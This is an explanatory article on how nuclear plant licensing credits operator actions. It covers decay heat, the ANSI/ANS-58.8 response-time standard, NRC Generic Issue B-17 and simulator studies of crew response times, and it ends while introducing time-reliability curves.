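# Operator action times and automatic grace periods in nuclear plant licensing

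## How a reactor accident unfolds and what credit for an action means

In an accident, a nuclear power plant relies on machinery that starts by itself and on the people who run the plant. Before a regulator licenses the plant, its designers must state which safety actions they leave to people and show that those people would have time to carry them out. Operator action times are the minutes designers must allow for these actions. A grace period is the time during which the plant maintains its safety functions without any action by personnel.

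In many countries, designers now plan for roughly thirty minutes before operators first need to act, and some newer plants rely on passive cooling, which needs no pumps, for three days or longer. These times come from the fact that nuclear fuel stays hot after the reactor stops, and from a legal convention about what a plant's owner may assume when arguing that the plant is safe.

### Decay heat

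A power reactor makes heat by fission, in which neutrons split uranium nuclei, which release more neutrons that split more nuclei. Control rods absorb neutrons, and when they drop into the core the chain reaction dies away within seconds. Engineers call this rapid shutdown a reactor trip. It stops the fission, but the fragments of the nuclei already split remain. These fission products are radioactive and continue to produce heat, called decay heat, "no matter what" (Touran, 2011).

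| Time after the trip | Share of full power | Heat from a 3,000-megawatt core | Water it could boil off per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6% | 180 MW | 290 tonnes |
| 1 hour | 1.3% | 40 MW | 64 tonnes |
| 1 day | 0.6% | 18 MW | 28 tonnes |
| 3 days | 0.4% | 12 MW | 19 tonnes |

The shares follow worked examples in the American Nuclear Society's 2005 standard, *Decay Heat Power in Light Water Reactors*, except for the last three, which are interpolated between its values. The megawatts and tonnes are calculated for a large reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, about a third of which becomes electricity, and for water already at its boiling point at ordinary pressure. Textbooks often give rounder and somewhat higher shares. For example, Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day.

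Decay heat falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Yoshida (2011) estimates in *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat* that the heat from fission products takes eight hours to drop to a tenth of its initial value and four months to drop to a hundredth. The first hours are therefore by far the most demanding, but operators or plant systems have to keep cooling the fuel for a very long time afterwards.

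Decay heat equal to about one percent of full power is enough to destroy a core. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the reactors had already shut down. JAEA's *Calculation of Decay Heat Causing Core Meltdown* traces the accident to the loss of electric power, which left the plant unable to remove decay heat. The owner, TEPCO, came to believe that fuel had melted on 12 March, within a day of the earthquake, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decay heat in Fukushima reactors*.

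### Three safety functions, with different clocks

Designers sort protection into three safety functions: shut down the chain reaction, cool the fuel, and contain the radioactive material.

Shutdown is usually the action that must happen soonest. While fission continues, the fuel produces full power, so each second of delay adds as much heat as about sixteen seconds of decay heat right after a trip, or about seventy-five seconds of decay heat an hour later. If a pump has stopped or a pipe has broken, the cooling system may be unable to remove that heat. No crew could dependably read an alarm and respond in the time available, so instruments trigger the trip automatically.

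Cooling varies more from one accident to another. If a very large pipe breaks, most of the water can leave the reactor vessel in under a minute, and emergency pumps have to start refilling it almost at once. A loss of feedwater, the supply that boils into steam and carries away the reactor's heat, unfolds more slowly because the water still in the system goes on absorbing heat for a while. How long depends partly on when the loss occurs. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide to judging what operators can do after a fire, notes that losing feedwater early is generally worse than losing it after a period of successful cooling.

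A failure later in the accident is not always easier to handle, though. The same guide gives the example of an emergency diesel generator that loses its cooling water. If the diesel is idle, operators can keep it from starting and save it for later, but if it is already running under load, it could fail in three minutes. An analyst therefore has to find the worst moment for each failure rather than assume that it is the first.

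Some containment actions are also more urgent than others. The containment structure is the strong building around the reactor. Valves in the pipes that pass through its wall must close early, before radioactive steam can escape through the pipes. Removing heat from the building may wait for minutes or hours, depending on the building's size and how much steam the accident has put into it.

### Safety analysis and credit

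The safety analysis is the calculation filed with the regulator to show that the plant stays within its limits in a set list of accidents. These are called design basis accidents, and regulations require the plant to be able to withstand them. A standard example is a break in a large coolant pipe.

Analysts make these calculations deliberately pessimistic. Regulators call this conservatism, which the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) defines as the use of assumptions that make the predicted consequences more severe than best-estimate assumptions would. An analyst might assume more decay heat than expected, a pump that fails to start and a crew that responds slowly, all in the same accident. If the modelled plant still stays within its limits, the real plant probably has some margin.

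Equipment or an operator action has credit if the analyst may count it in the plant's favour. The CNSC glossary defines "crediting" as "assuming the correct operation of a structure, system or component, or correct operator action". The calculation therefore assumes that a credited pump starts when needed and that a credited operator opens the right valve at the right time. It treats an uncredited pump as absent, even if the pump is installed at the plant.

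Credit for an action doesn't limit what the crew may do in an accident. Suppose a plant has a fire pump that could supply cooling water with some improvising. The owner may leave the pump out of the safety analysis, but the crew can still use it in an accident, and everyone would want them to. However, the owner may not hold a licence if its safety argument depends on the crew thinking to use the pump.

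Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation explains this difference to its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). It says operators should be able to start a safety system by hand if they see the need for it before the automatic signal arrives, and should be free to try to restore one that has failed. The safety case (the British term for the documented argument that a plant is safe) does not rely on either action. But operators should not be able to switch off or throttle a correctly working system while a protection signal still demands it.

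An owner who claims credit for an early operator action must also give the regulator evidence that a person could perform it: a clear alarm, a simple task, written instructions, regular training, and feedback on whether the action has worked. ONR wants that evidence to allow time for the operators' other tasks at that moment.

ONR accepts best-estimate calculations instead of pessimistic ones for severe accidents, which are beyond the design basis and may involve a melting core. It also accepts best-estimate calculations for probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how likely different accident sequences are. Two analyses of the same plant can therefore assume different start times for the same action without either being wrong.

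### The crew, the procedures and the field

Operators take most credited actions in the control room. The crew there usually consists of licensed reactor operators at the controls and a supervisor who directs them from written emergency procedures. Modern procedures are largely symptom-based, which means the crew respond to instrument readings, such as falling pressure or a low water level, without first having to identify the accident.

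A field action is carried out in the plant, at a valve or an electrical breaker, and takes longer than a control room action mainly because of the practical steps involved. Someone in the control room has to recognise the problem, decide what to do, and reach a colleague by radio or telephone, who then has to walk to the equipment. The NRC's fire guide adds the time needed to fetch keys, ladders or breathing apparatus and to check that the action has worked. It also warns of locked doors and stiff handwheels, which rarely occur in rehearsals.

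### The time line

Every dispute about operator action times comes down to the positions of a few points on one line.

```
initiating                 diagnosis    execution       last effective    physical
event        indication    ends         ends            moment            limit
|------------|-------------|------------|    margin     | system response |
             |<----- time required ---->|
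             |<------------ time available ------------>|
```

The initiating event is the failure or disturbance that starts the sequence. Indication is the moment when an alarm or display first shows that the operators need to act. The operators diagnose the problem, choose a response, and execute it. The equipment they use then needs time to start and take effect. The physical limit is the point at which damage begins. The last effective moment is the latest time at which the action still works, which is the physical limit minus the time the equipment needs.

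Time available runs from indication to the last effective moment. Time required is what people need, from indication, to detect, diagnose, decide and carry out the action. An action can earn credit only if

time required + margin ≤ time available

where the margin covers errors in both estimates.

Authors measure the available time from different starting points. A diagram in Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* measures the total time available from the initiating event. Counting from the alarm gives the same figure if the alarm sounds at once, but the two figures can differ by many minutes when a fault develops silently, so any quoted figure needs to come with its starting point.

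One credited action at older plants, switching the emergency pumps to recirculation, shows the difference between the two times. After a pipe break, these pumps inject water from a storage tank. Before the tank runs dry, they must switch to drawing up the water that has spilled onto the containment floor and sending it round again. The NRC's *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* records that operators in some pressurised water reactors made this switch by hand, and that the time they had depended on the size of the break.

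In an example with invented round numbers, the tank holds 1,200 tonnes, and an alarm sounds when a fifth of that, 240 tonnes, remains. A large break makes the pumps draw 40 tonnes a minute, so the tank will be empty six minutes after the alarm. A small break makes them draw 5 tonnes a minute, which leaves forty-eight minutes. The valves take one minute to move, so the time available to the crew is five minutes after the large break and forty-seven after the small one. The crew, the alarm and the valves are the same in both cases. If the crew need four minutes, the margin is one minute after the large break and forty-three after the small one. Better training might cut the crew's four minutes to three, but it would not change the time available.

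Engineers and human-factors specialists therefore work on the two quantities separately. The time available comes from a model of the plant. In *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3*, Prošek, Mavko and Čepin (2009) used a computer code that simulates water and heat flow in a reactor to find how long operators would have before the core was damaged. One case in their report, which the NRC published, was a small or medium loss of coolant in which the crew must start the backup feedwater supply by hand.

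Analysts estimate the time required by breaking the task into steps, watching crews perform it on a simulator, or timing a walk-through in the plant. Under the NRC fire guide, a crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that an action is feasible, meaning possible within the time available. To call it reliable, the owner must show that different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high rate of success. The guide expects only a simple justification when people have several hours for a straightforward task. When the task is complicated and they have tens of minutes at most, the guide says this kind of pass-or-fail analysis may be unable to justify the action at all.

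The time required and the time available are both ranges, so a more exact analysis estimates the probability that the first exceeds the second. The NRC has funded work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on ways to determine that probability. Even an accurate estimate would leave out part of the risk, because operators with plenty of time can still misread a situation. ONR cautions its inspectors that available time is never the only influence on how operators perform and may not be the main one.

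### Automate, allow or redesign

A designer can automate a safety action, leave it to operators after a set time, or change the plant so that the action is no longer needed. The American Nuclear Society listed the same three options in an earlier edition of its standard on operator response times, in a scope statement that GlobalSpec reproduces.

For the water tank, automation means a level sensor that moves the valves. The argument for it is strongest early in an accident. When NRC staff assessed the question in 1982, they assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful first period and once in 1,000 later on. On those figures, operators fail about 100 times as often as automatic controls at the start and about 10 times as often later. The staff had not measured these rates and described the uncertainties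 in their analysis as very large, so the ratios are better taken as evidence of what regulators believed.

Leaving the switch to operators is defensible after the small break in the example but hard to defend after the large one. The designer could raise the level at which the alarm sounds so that operators learn of the problem sooner. This would increase the time available without changing the time required.

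A redesign might use a bigger tank. Some newer plants instead put the tank inside the containment building, where spilled water drains back into it, so there is no need to switch to recirculation. If a safety case cannot support its claims about operators, ONR expects the owner to change the plant, or how it runs, until those claims are either unnecessary or supported by evidence.

All of this is easier to do before a plant is built. In the 1982 assessment, the NRC staff estimated that equipment and installation for more automation would cost $500,000 for each older plant and $250,000 for each newer one, since newer plants already had to switch to recirculation automatically.

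## The US standard for operator response times

To compare time required with time available, a designer often needs an estimate of the time required before the plant has procedures or a crew to test. In the United States, that estimate has come from ANSI/ANS-58.8, a standard that the American Nuclear Society writes and the American National Standards Institute approves. The designer uses it to calculate the time in minutes from how often the accident is likely to happen and how many actions the operators must take.

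The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) sets these minutes as minimum values. A plant must give its operators at least that long before the owner can claim credit for their actions. If it gives them less, the designer has to automate the action or change the plant. The 1994 edition applies to light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, and only to design basis accidents that trip the reactor automatically.

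### Minutes by accident frequency

The total response time is the time to diagnose the accident plus the time to act, and both are longer for rarer accidents. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the values below, where n is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch, in one operator action.

| Class of event | Expected frequency per reactor per year | Diagnosis (minutes) | Action (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
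|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-frequency incident | 0.1 or more | 5 | 1 + n | 6 + n |
| Infrequent incident | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 | 3 + n | 13 + n |
| Limiting fault | 0.000001 to 0.01 | 20 | 5 + n | 25 + n |

Each manipulation adds one minute, whatever the accident. If the crew must close two valves and start a pump, n is 3, and the action needs 9 minutes after a moderate-frequency incident and 28 after a limiting fault. The class of the accident usually matters more than the length of the task, because moving from the most frequent class to the rarest adds 19 minutes, as much as 19 extra manipulations.

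Allowing more time for rarer accidents makes some sense, because crews encounter common ones in service or rehearse them often, while a rare accident may set off dozens of alarms in a pattern nobody on shift has seen. But frequency is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a rare accident can be easier to recognize than a common one. In early simulator exercises, crews' response times had no systematic link to the severity of the event.

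Lee and colleagues trace the values to simulator measurements from 1984, some made by the reactor builder Westinghouse and some sponsored by EPRI, the US power industry's research institute. They describe the values as estimates at the 95% probability level, pooled from several plants. That would mean about nineteen in twenty responses were at least this fast.

In the water tank example from the previous section, whether the action can be credited depends on when the clock starts. After the large break, the tank lasts thirty minutes. The low-level alarm sounds at minute 24, and the crew can switch to recirculation no later than minute 29. A large pipe break is a limiting fault, so the formula requires 25 + n minutes. If the clock starts with the alarms that announce the break, the crew have 29 minutes, enough for four manipulations. If it starts with the low-level alarm, they have only five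 minutes and the action can't be credited. Lee and colleagues start the diagnosis interval at the event alarm, which supports the longer count. A designer who uses that count assumes that the crew understood the break early and have been waiting for the tank to run down.

### The letdown line break

Lee and colleagues work through a break in the letdown line, a pipe that draws a small flow of water out of the reactor's cooling system so that the plant can clean it and control its volume. If the line breaks, water escapes until someone isolates it. Assuming that one manipulation is enough, the formula gives:

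- 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 minutes if the break is a moderate-frequency incident
- 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 minutes if it is an infrequent incident
- 20 + 5 + 1 = 26 minutes if it is a limiting fault

Safety analyses for Korea's standard nuclear plants classify this break as a moderate-frequency incident, while those for System 80, the American reference design for those plants, classify it as an infrequent one. The Korean classification cuts the formula's time from 14 minutes to 7, although the pipe, the valve and the crew's task are the same.

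The times in the licensing analyses match neither figure. The analyses for the Korean plants credit no operator action for the first 30 minutes, more than four times what the formula requires for their class. For System 80, the NRC allowed credit after 10 minutes, four minutes less than the formula requires for an infrequent incident. The NRC had therefore accepted an operator action that would fail the 1994 test, though Lee and colleagues don't comment on the shortfall.

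They work for KEPCO E&C, a Korean engineering company, and argue that the 30-minute assumption is too conservative for the more frequent events. The argument has some merit, because a longer leak in the calculation means a larger calculated release, which uses up margin that the designer might want elsewhere. They accept that someone would have to verify that the standard suits the operating Korean plants, and that the plants' alarm procedures would need to set out the operators' steps more clearly.

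The 7-minute figure is uncertain, for reasons that apply to the formula generally. Lee and colleagues count from the start of the break, which is right only if an alarm sounds at once. They also allow no time between the end of diagnosis and the step in the procedure that tells the crew to act, though their time line shows these as separate points. The 1994 edition covers only accidents that trip the reactor automatically, and Lee and colleagues don't say whether a letdown line break would do that.

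The boundaries between classes also cause problems. A single manipulation needs 7 minutes if engineers estimate that an event happens 0.11 times a year, but 14 minutes if they estimate 0.09, and few frequency estimates are good enough to distinguish the two. Moving an event into a more frequent class shortens the time needed, but regulators usually tolerate only smaller consequences from events they expect more often.

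### Conditions besides time

To be credited, an operator action must meet a further condition besides the time requirement. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) quotes the 1984 edition, which allows operators to perform a safety action only where "a single operator error of one manipulation" would not take the plant beyond its design requirements. For example, if the crew must open one of two neighbouring valves, and opening the wrong one would drain the tank they need, the action fails this condition even if they have an hour.

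Designers apply a similar rule to equipment, where they assume that any one component may fail and show that the plant can cope. The rule for operators covers only one wrong manipulation, such as a slip of the hand. A crew that has misread the accident may carry out a series of manipulations, each correct for the accident they think they have. The formula protects against that only through the diagnosis time.

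The standard also has requirements for instruments. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) included guidelines for the displays, controls and alarms operators would need, and the 1994 edition kept a clause on instrumentation. The formula depends on these instruments because operators can't begin diagnosis until something in the control room shows a problem.

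The 1994 edition has a separate clause and separate times for field actions, as the American Nuclear Society's table of contents shows. A designer therefore shouldn't apply the control room times to a handwheel out in the plant. The edition's formula is a default for when nothing better is available, and the edition makes an exception for performance data. The NRC likewise told owners in 1997 that they could use times from other sources if the analysis behind them considered human performance.

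The standard's times also do not prescribe how quickly a crew should act in an accident. The 1994 edition rules out using them as a basis for staffing or for the action times in procedures or training. It also states, in a passage the NRC quotes in its fire guide, that real operators are expected to act faster. If the formula gives 14 minutes and a crew usually finishes in six, the other eight minutes are intended as margin, which would be lost if a supervisor told the crew to take the full 14.

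### From design rule to plant record

In the 1970s, the American Nuclear Society's draft standard, then numbered N660, already sorted operator actions into required, optional and unplanned. Required actions were those needed to meet the plant's design limits. Optional actions could improve matters, but the consequences had to be acceptable without them. Unplanned actions were for situations nobody had foreseen. The draft set criteria only for required actions, which are the ones that need credit.

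The first full edition of the standard came out in September 1984. According to a 1991 conference summary, *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, that edition gave simple timing rules for preliminary design, when engineers decide whether operators or automatic systems will start a safety function. By 1991 a working group was comparing those rules with newer industry data to see whether the times, or the reasoning behind them, needed to change. A new edition followed in 1994, and the American Nuclear Society reaffirmed it in 2017.

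Its replacement, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), has a different purpose and drops the word "design" from the title. It covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements for "time-limited manual actions", which people must finish within a set time. These actions may relate to a design basis accident or to another part of the licensing basis, the requirements and commitments that the owner must meet. The scope is no longer limited to accidents with an automatic trip. The society reaffirmed this edition in October 2024, and it remains current.

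The older editions helped engineers decide what to automate in a plant that might not have been built yet. The 2019 scope suits an owner who already has a list of manual actions and must keep it valid for decades. If the owner installs a pump that empties a tank faster, the time available shrinks. If a new procedure adds two checks, the time required grows. Either change can leave too little time for an action that passed when the plant was new, so someone has to check for this.

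It is less clear how much of the 1994 arithmetic the 2019 edition keeps. Its scope no longer mentions minimum intervals that a design must meet to earn credit, and its emphasis on calculating and validating times suggests that owners are now expected to work out their own. The 2019 edition may have dropped the 5, 10 and 20 minutes or kept them as starting values, and the published scope doesn't show which. Citations of these numbers should therefore attribute them to the 1994 edition.

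### Generic Issue B-17

While engineers were writing the standard, the NRC was considering whether it needed its own rule. In 1978 it opened Generic Issue B-17, one of its safety questions common to many plants, to decide whether to set a time criterion for operator actions, including a way to determine which actions had to be automatic. A second issue, *Issue 27*, came out of reviews of plant designs and emergency procedures. It covered much the same question, so the agency merged the two.

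The NRC's *Item B-17* records a March 1982 staff estimate of the benefit of more automation. The staff used man-rem, a unit of collective radiation dose. If a thousand people each receive one rem, the collective dose is 1,000 man-rem. The staff put the total risk from all plants at 280,000 man-rem and attributed 40% of it, or 112,000, to operator error. They then divided the 112,000 equally between the short-term response to an accident and the longer recovery. Multiplying down each column of this table gives their results.

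| Step in the estimate | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from operator error | 56,000 man-rem | 56,000 man-rem |
| Share of emergency actions that operators take | 10% | 50% |
| Share of those actions that would become automatic | 50% | 20% |
| Reduction in failures when a machine takes over | 99% | 90% |
| Risk averted | 2,800 man-rem | 5,000 man-rem |

The reductions in the fourth row follow from the failure rates quoted in the previous section. The total benefit was 7,800 man-rem, or about 50 man-rem per reactor.

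The staff compared this with a cost of $72 million: $14.3 million for design work at 143 plants, $53.7 million for equipment and installation, and $4 million for the NRC's own work. The total came to about $9,200 per man-rem averted, and the staff gave the issue medium priority.

The second row of the table looks like a mistake. The 56,000 man-rem already includes only the risk from operators' errors, so multiplying it by the share of emergency actions that operators take discounts it twice. Without that row, automation would avert about 27,700 man-rem in the short term and 10,100 in the long term. The total would be almost five times the staff's figure, and the cost would fall to about $1,900 per man-rem.

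Some discount is appropriate if the 40% includes errors that automation would not prevent, such as faulty maintenance or switching off a working system. But the share of actions that operators take doesn't measure how large the discount should be.

By contrast, the failure rate assumed for operators in the short term hardly affects the result. If operators failed once in 1,000 times instead of once in 100, the short-term benefit would fall only from about 2,800 to 2,500 man-rem, because automatic controls would still prevent nine in ten of those failures. The reliability of the automatic controls matters more. If they failed once in 1,000 demands, the same rate that the staff assumed for operators in the long term, the long-term benefit would disappear and the total benefit would drop by about two-thirds.

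The estimate also omits automation faults other than failure to start, such as a valve opening when it shouldn't or a common-cause failure disabling several channels at once. The staff assumed that the new controls would cost no more to maintain than the manual ones they replaced.

The staff wrote that an analysis of specific designs could change the result by one to two orders of magnitude in either direction. Two orders of magnitude would put the cost anywhere between about $90 and $900,000 per man-rem, a range that includes both clearly worthwhile and clearly wasteful spending. They recommended a more rigorous analysis once proper criteria existed.

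### The attempt to endorse the standard

There was little data on which to base criteria. The NRC had commissioned a research programme at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which collected response times from training simulators and from events at real plants. In the programme's final report, *Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1984), Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues found that existing figures on human performance came mostly from other fields, such as aviation and military operations, or from expert opinion.

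They proposed a computer model rather than turn these into another table of minutes. The model simulated a crew detecting a disturbance, working out what it means, operating the equipment and recovering from errors. Its output was a probability distribution for the time to complete the action correctly, whereas the standard gives a single minimum. The model represented the plant crudely, as a fixed delay between the malfunction and the moment when the plant would pass its safety limits.

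A decade later, in 1995, the NRC staff chose the simpler route and proposed Regulatory Guide 1.164, which would have endorsed the 1994 standard and closed B-17. A regulatory guide describes methods that the staff accept, so owners could have relied on the formula with some confidence. *Draft Regulatory Guide 1040* (Larkins, 1995) reported that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews safety questions for the agency, had no objection in June to releasing a draft for comment.

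In November the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards opposed the final version. In *Proposed Final Regulatory Guide 1.164* (1995), the committee found "no technical basis" for the minimum times in what the staff had presented. It said that comparisons with simulator exercises did not show the times to be suitably conservative, and noted that the standard did not address advanced plants. Three members added that the staff had relied partly on the Operator Reliability Experiments, a set of simulator trials that had no independent peer review and whose data the staff had not had access to.

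"No technical basis" may sound too strong, because the standard did have an appendix on the bases for its times. In the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), the committee described its earlier objection more narrowly, saying that the technical basis had not been available for review. That wording is better because the times could have been good. Even so, a regulator shouldn't endorse a safety margin that neither its staff nor its advisers can check.

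The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide; Issuance, Availability* (1996) announced a second draft that still endorsed the standard, listed the committee's objections and invited comments and supporting data. The NRC staff later agreed to consider alternatives to a time criterion.

In 2000 the NRC closed B-17 with no new requirement, and the committee agreed. The staff argued that the agency had dealt with the safety concern in other ways since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Operators now had better training, simulators modelled on their own plants and symptom-based procedures. Plants had minimum staffing levels, and every owner had completed a study of its plant's weaknesses. The staff also argued that requiring more automation would not be cost-effective or make the public substantially safer.

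These are good reasons to think that operators had become more reliable, but they don't answer the 1978 question of how much time people must have if an action is to be left to them. The NRC closed the issue without setting a general threshold.

The committee's one remaining worry was that the staff might still endorse the 1994 standard for owners who wanted to rely on operators instead of automatic equipment, and it asked to see the staff's evaluation first. Engineers had developed the standard partly to show when automation was necessary, but endorsing it for this use might have let owners avoid automation.

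### How US reviewers use it now

The NRC used the standard in its reviews without formally endorsing it. In 1997 the NRC said it had relied on the 1984 edition when evaluating changes that gave operators new actions, although the 1994 edition had been out for three years. It later included the idea of building in extra time in its fire guide, but not the standard's specific times.

The NRC's *Standard Review Plan 18.0 Human Factors Engineering* (2016), which tells staff how to review an application, lists ANSI/ANS-58.8 as one of six acceptable ways to estimate how long the parts of a task take. The others include operator interviews, control room mock-ups and expert panels. A footnote accepts the standard's way of breaking a task into parts, but warns that the time intervals were validated on analog controls and may not be accurate for this use.

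The warning matters because this part of the plan developed from 2009 NRC draft guidance on manual actions as a backup for digital protection systems. Switches on an analog panel are always in the same place, but an operator using a digital panel may first have to find the right screen, or may be able to do several things from the same screen. One minute per manipulation could therefore be too short or too long.

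Reviewers now expect the plant's owner to estimate the time required for an action at that plant and then test the estimate. The owner also adds a margin, which can be the longest time the crew would need to recover from any single credible error. A margin set this way expresses the old single-error condition as an amount of time. Licensed crews then perform the action on a simulator of the plant. Their average time must be no longer than the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available.

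Suppose the plant allows 20 minutes, the estimate is 9 and the margin is 4. A crew that takes 12 minutes passes, because 12 plus 4 is 16, as long as the average for all crews is no more than 9. A crew that takes 17 minutes fails, because 17 plus 4 is 21, even though it finished before the limit. If the owner can't find a manual strategy that works, then under the plan, the owner should consider automation.

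Reviewers look more closely at any action with less than 30 minutes between the time required and the time available. This includes every action that a crew must complete within 30 minutes of the first indication, and therefore most of the cases where a designer would have wanted to use the formula. The plan is guidance, so owners may propose another method, but they have to explain how it differs and why it is acceptable. An owner who relied only on the 1994 response times for a digital control room would have to explain why the footnote's warning didn't apply.

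## How quickly control room crews respond in simulators and real events

The engineers who drafted ANSI/ANS-58.8 in the 1970s had little evidence of how long control room crews take to respond. According to Bott and Haas's *Safety Related Operator Action*, the first draft, released in 1973, started from a "ten-minute rule", under which designers often did not rely on operator action during the first ten minutes of an accident. The rule had no documented basis. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US regulator, voted against the draft. The commission favoured more automation and suggested margins as long as an hour.

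Serious accidents had been too rare for plant records alone to show whether ten minutes or an hour was the better estimate of crew response time. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory therefore planned to time crews in training simulators and then look for real events involving the same faults. If simulator and real times differed consistently, the researchers could correct the simulator times and use them to estimate response times for accidents that had never happened.

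### The Oak Ridge exercises

*Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (1982) describes how Beare, Crowe and colleagues timed 24 teams as they dealt with ten faults in a simulator of a boiling water reactor, the type that makes steam directly in the core. The teams came from three utilities and had four or five members each, nearly all licensed operators. They were on refresher courses, and nobody told them which fault was coming. A computer logged the alarms and meters and checked the position of every switch four times a second.

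The response time ran from the first cue, usually an alarm, to the team's first significant action. The full time required is longer, because a crew may have many more steps to complete. The response time corresponds most closely to the diagnosis time in the draft standard, which was unchanged from the 1994 edition.

| Fault | Class of event | Median (seconds) | 95th percentile (seconds) | Diagnosis time in the draft (seconds) |
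|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater control failure | Moderate frequency | 12 | 69 | 300 |
| Loss of shutdown cooling | Moderate frequency | 7 | 57 | 300 |
| Feedwater pump trip | Moderate frequency | 10 | 55 | 300 |
| Turbine trip | Moderate frequency | 17 | 54 | 300 |
| Condenser tube leak | Moderate frequency | 75 | 322 | 300 |
| Radioactivity in cooling water | Moderate frequency | 112 | 297 | 300 |
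| Loss of condenser vacuum | Moderate frequency | 185 | 387 | 300 |
| Loss of off-site power | Infrequent | 12 | 55 | 600 |
| Relief valve stuck open | Infrequent | 89 | 350 | 600 |
| Fuel damage | Limiting fault | 7 | 22 | 1,200 |

The standard's writing group had chosen to compare its times with the 95th percentile of crew responses, and at that level the draft's times were long enough for eight of the ten faults. The two exceptions aren't very worrying. For the condenser leak, the 95th percentile exceeded the draft's time by only 22 seconds. For the loss of vacuum, timing started when the fault began, so some of the 387 seconds passed before anyone knew there was a problem. All but one of the teams acted before any alarm sounded, because they had noticed the generator's output slowly falling.

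The more serious problem for the draft is that the response times were unrelated to the classes. The teams reacted to fuel damage, the rarest fault, about as fast as to anything else, because the alarms were unmistakable and the first steps were simple. They took much longer to respond to the stuck relief valve because someone had to leave the main control boards and read a temperature recorder on a back panel to find out which valve had opened. Beare and colleagues concluded that the information available to the operators probably mattered at least as much as their familiarity with the event. They also doubted that familiarity depends on how often an event happens, since every operator had practised for a large pipe break but none had seen one in a working plant.

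This is a good argument against sorting response times by event frequency, but the exercises included only one limiting fault and two infrequent incidents, too few to settle the question. The draft also allowed more time on the grounds that severe accidents are more stressful. Beare and colleagues accepted that their data couldn't test this, because everyone in the room knew that the fuel damage wasn't real.

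The exercises also didn't test the time per manipulation, because none of the ten faults called for a suitable series of switch operations. That time was 45 seconds in the draft and became one minute in the 1994 edition.

### Differences between crews

Response times varied widely around each median. Eighteen teams completed the relief valve exercise, with response times ranging from 14 to 262 seconds.

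In Beare and colleagues' simulator study, slow responses were spread across the teams, so a utility could not have eliminated most of them by retraining a few weak teams. The study ranked the teams on every fault and averaged each team's ranks. Scores could have ranged from 1, for a team that was always fastest, to about 22, for one that was always slowest, but they ran only from 7.75 to 15.5 because a team that was slow on one fault was often quick on the next. A good overall record is therefore weak evidence that a crew will be quick in any particular accident. The three utilities did not differ significantly either, even though the simulator copied the control room of only one of them.

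The size of the teams probably made the results look better than they would in a plant, where two or three people usually ran a reactor, because the clock stopped as soon as any team member acted. If each person has an even chance of being faster than average, the chance that a team includes at least one faster-than-average person is 94% for a team of four and 75% for a team of two.

A quick first action did not guarantee a good outcome. When the feedwater control failed, the median response took 12 seconds, but eight crews did not control the water level before the reactor tripped. The time of the first action doesn't show how many crews succeeded before the physical limit, which is what a designer needs to know for a fault like this.

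### Simulator times and plant times

Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong. In the feedwater exercise, eight teams reacted before the alarm sounded, about eight seconds into the fault. Beare and colleagues thought crews would react this early less often in a real control room.

Operators may respond much faster in simulators than in real events. Krois and Haas (1985), in *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data*, report that experienced boiling water reactor operators responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than in records of plant events. They called these results suggestive but "certainly not conclusive".

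If crews took six times as long in real events as in simulators, most of their response times would no longer fit within the draft standard's allowances. The 95th percentile for a turbine trip would rise from 54 seconds to 324, slightly more than the five minutes allowed. All seven moderate-frequency incidents would exceed their allowances, and the response to the stuck relief valve would take 35 minutes against an allowance of ten. Only the responses to the loss of off-site power and the fuel damage would still be within their allowances. This is a rough check, because the factor may not hold for every fault, but it shows how much of the apparent margin depends on treating simulator times as real ones.

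The plant records may overstate the difference. Operators wrote many of the times in logs by hand, sometimes well after the event, and rounded them to the nearest minute, which is far too coarse for a response that takes ten seconds. Operators may also respond more slowly when nothing is urgent, and those times are a poor guide for a designer who wants to know how fast they could act.

Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky (1982), in *Response times of nuclear power plant operations*, found that response times in plant records were much longer and more varied for faults that developed slowly than for faults that appeared suddenly. The simulator times did not show this difference. This is probably because a real fault arrives in the middle of other work, perhaps with a misleading instrument or equipment out for repair, while an instructor usually presents the fault on its own.

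No single correction factor would work for every plant, however. In the first comparison for pressurised water reactors, relatively inexperienced crews took at least as long in the simulator as crews did in real events, according to plant records. The two sets of times were closer when the researchers used records from the plant that the simulator copied. The factor of six to seven therefore applies only to one group of crews and one set of events, and the calibration that Oak Ridge had planned never became a general rule.

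### Time-reliability curves

A safety analyst usually wants to know the probability that a crew will not have responded within the time available, such as ten minutes. A time-reliability curve gives that probability for any length of time. Most analysts assume that response times are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This assumption suits response times because a few crews usually take far longer than the rest.

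The curve needs two numbers, the median response time m and the spread σ, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the times. Then

P(no response by time t) = 1 − Φ( ln(t/m) / σ )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

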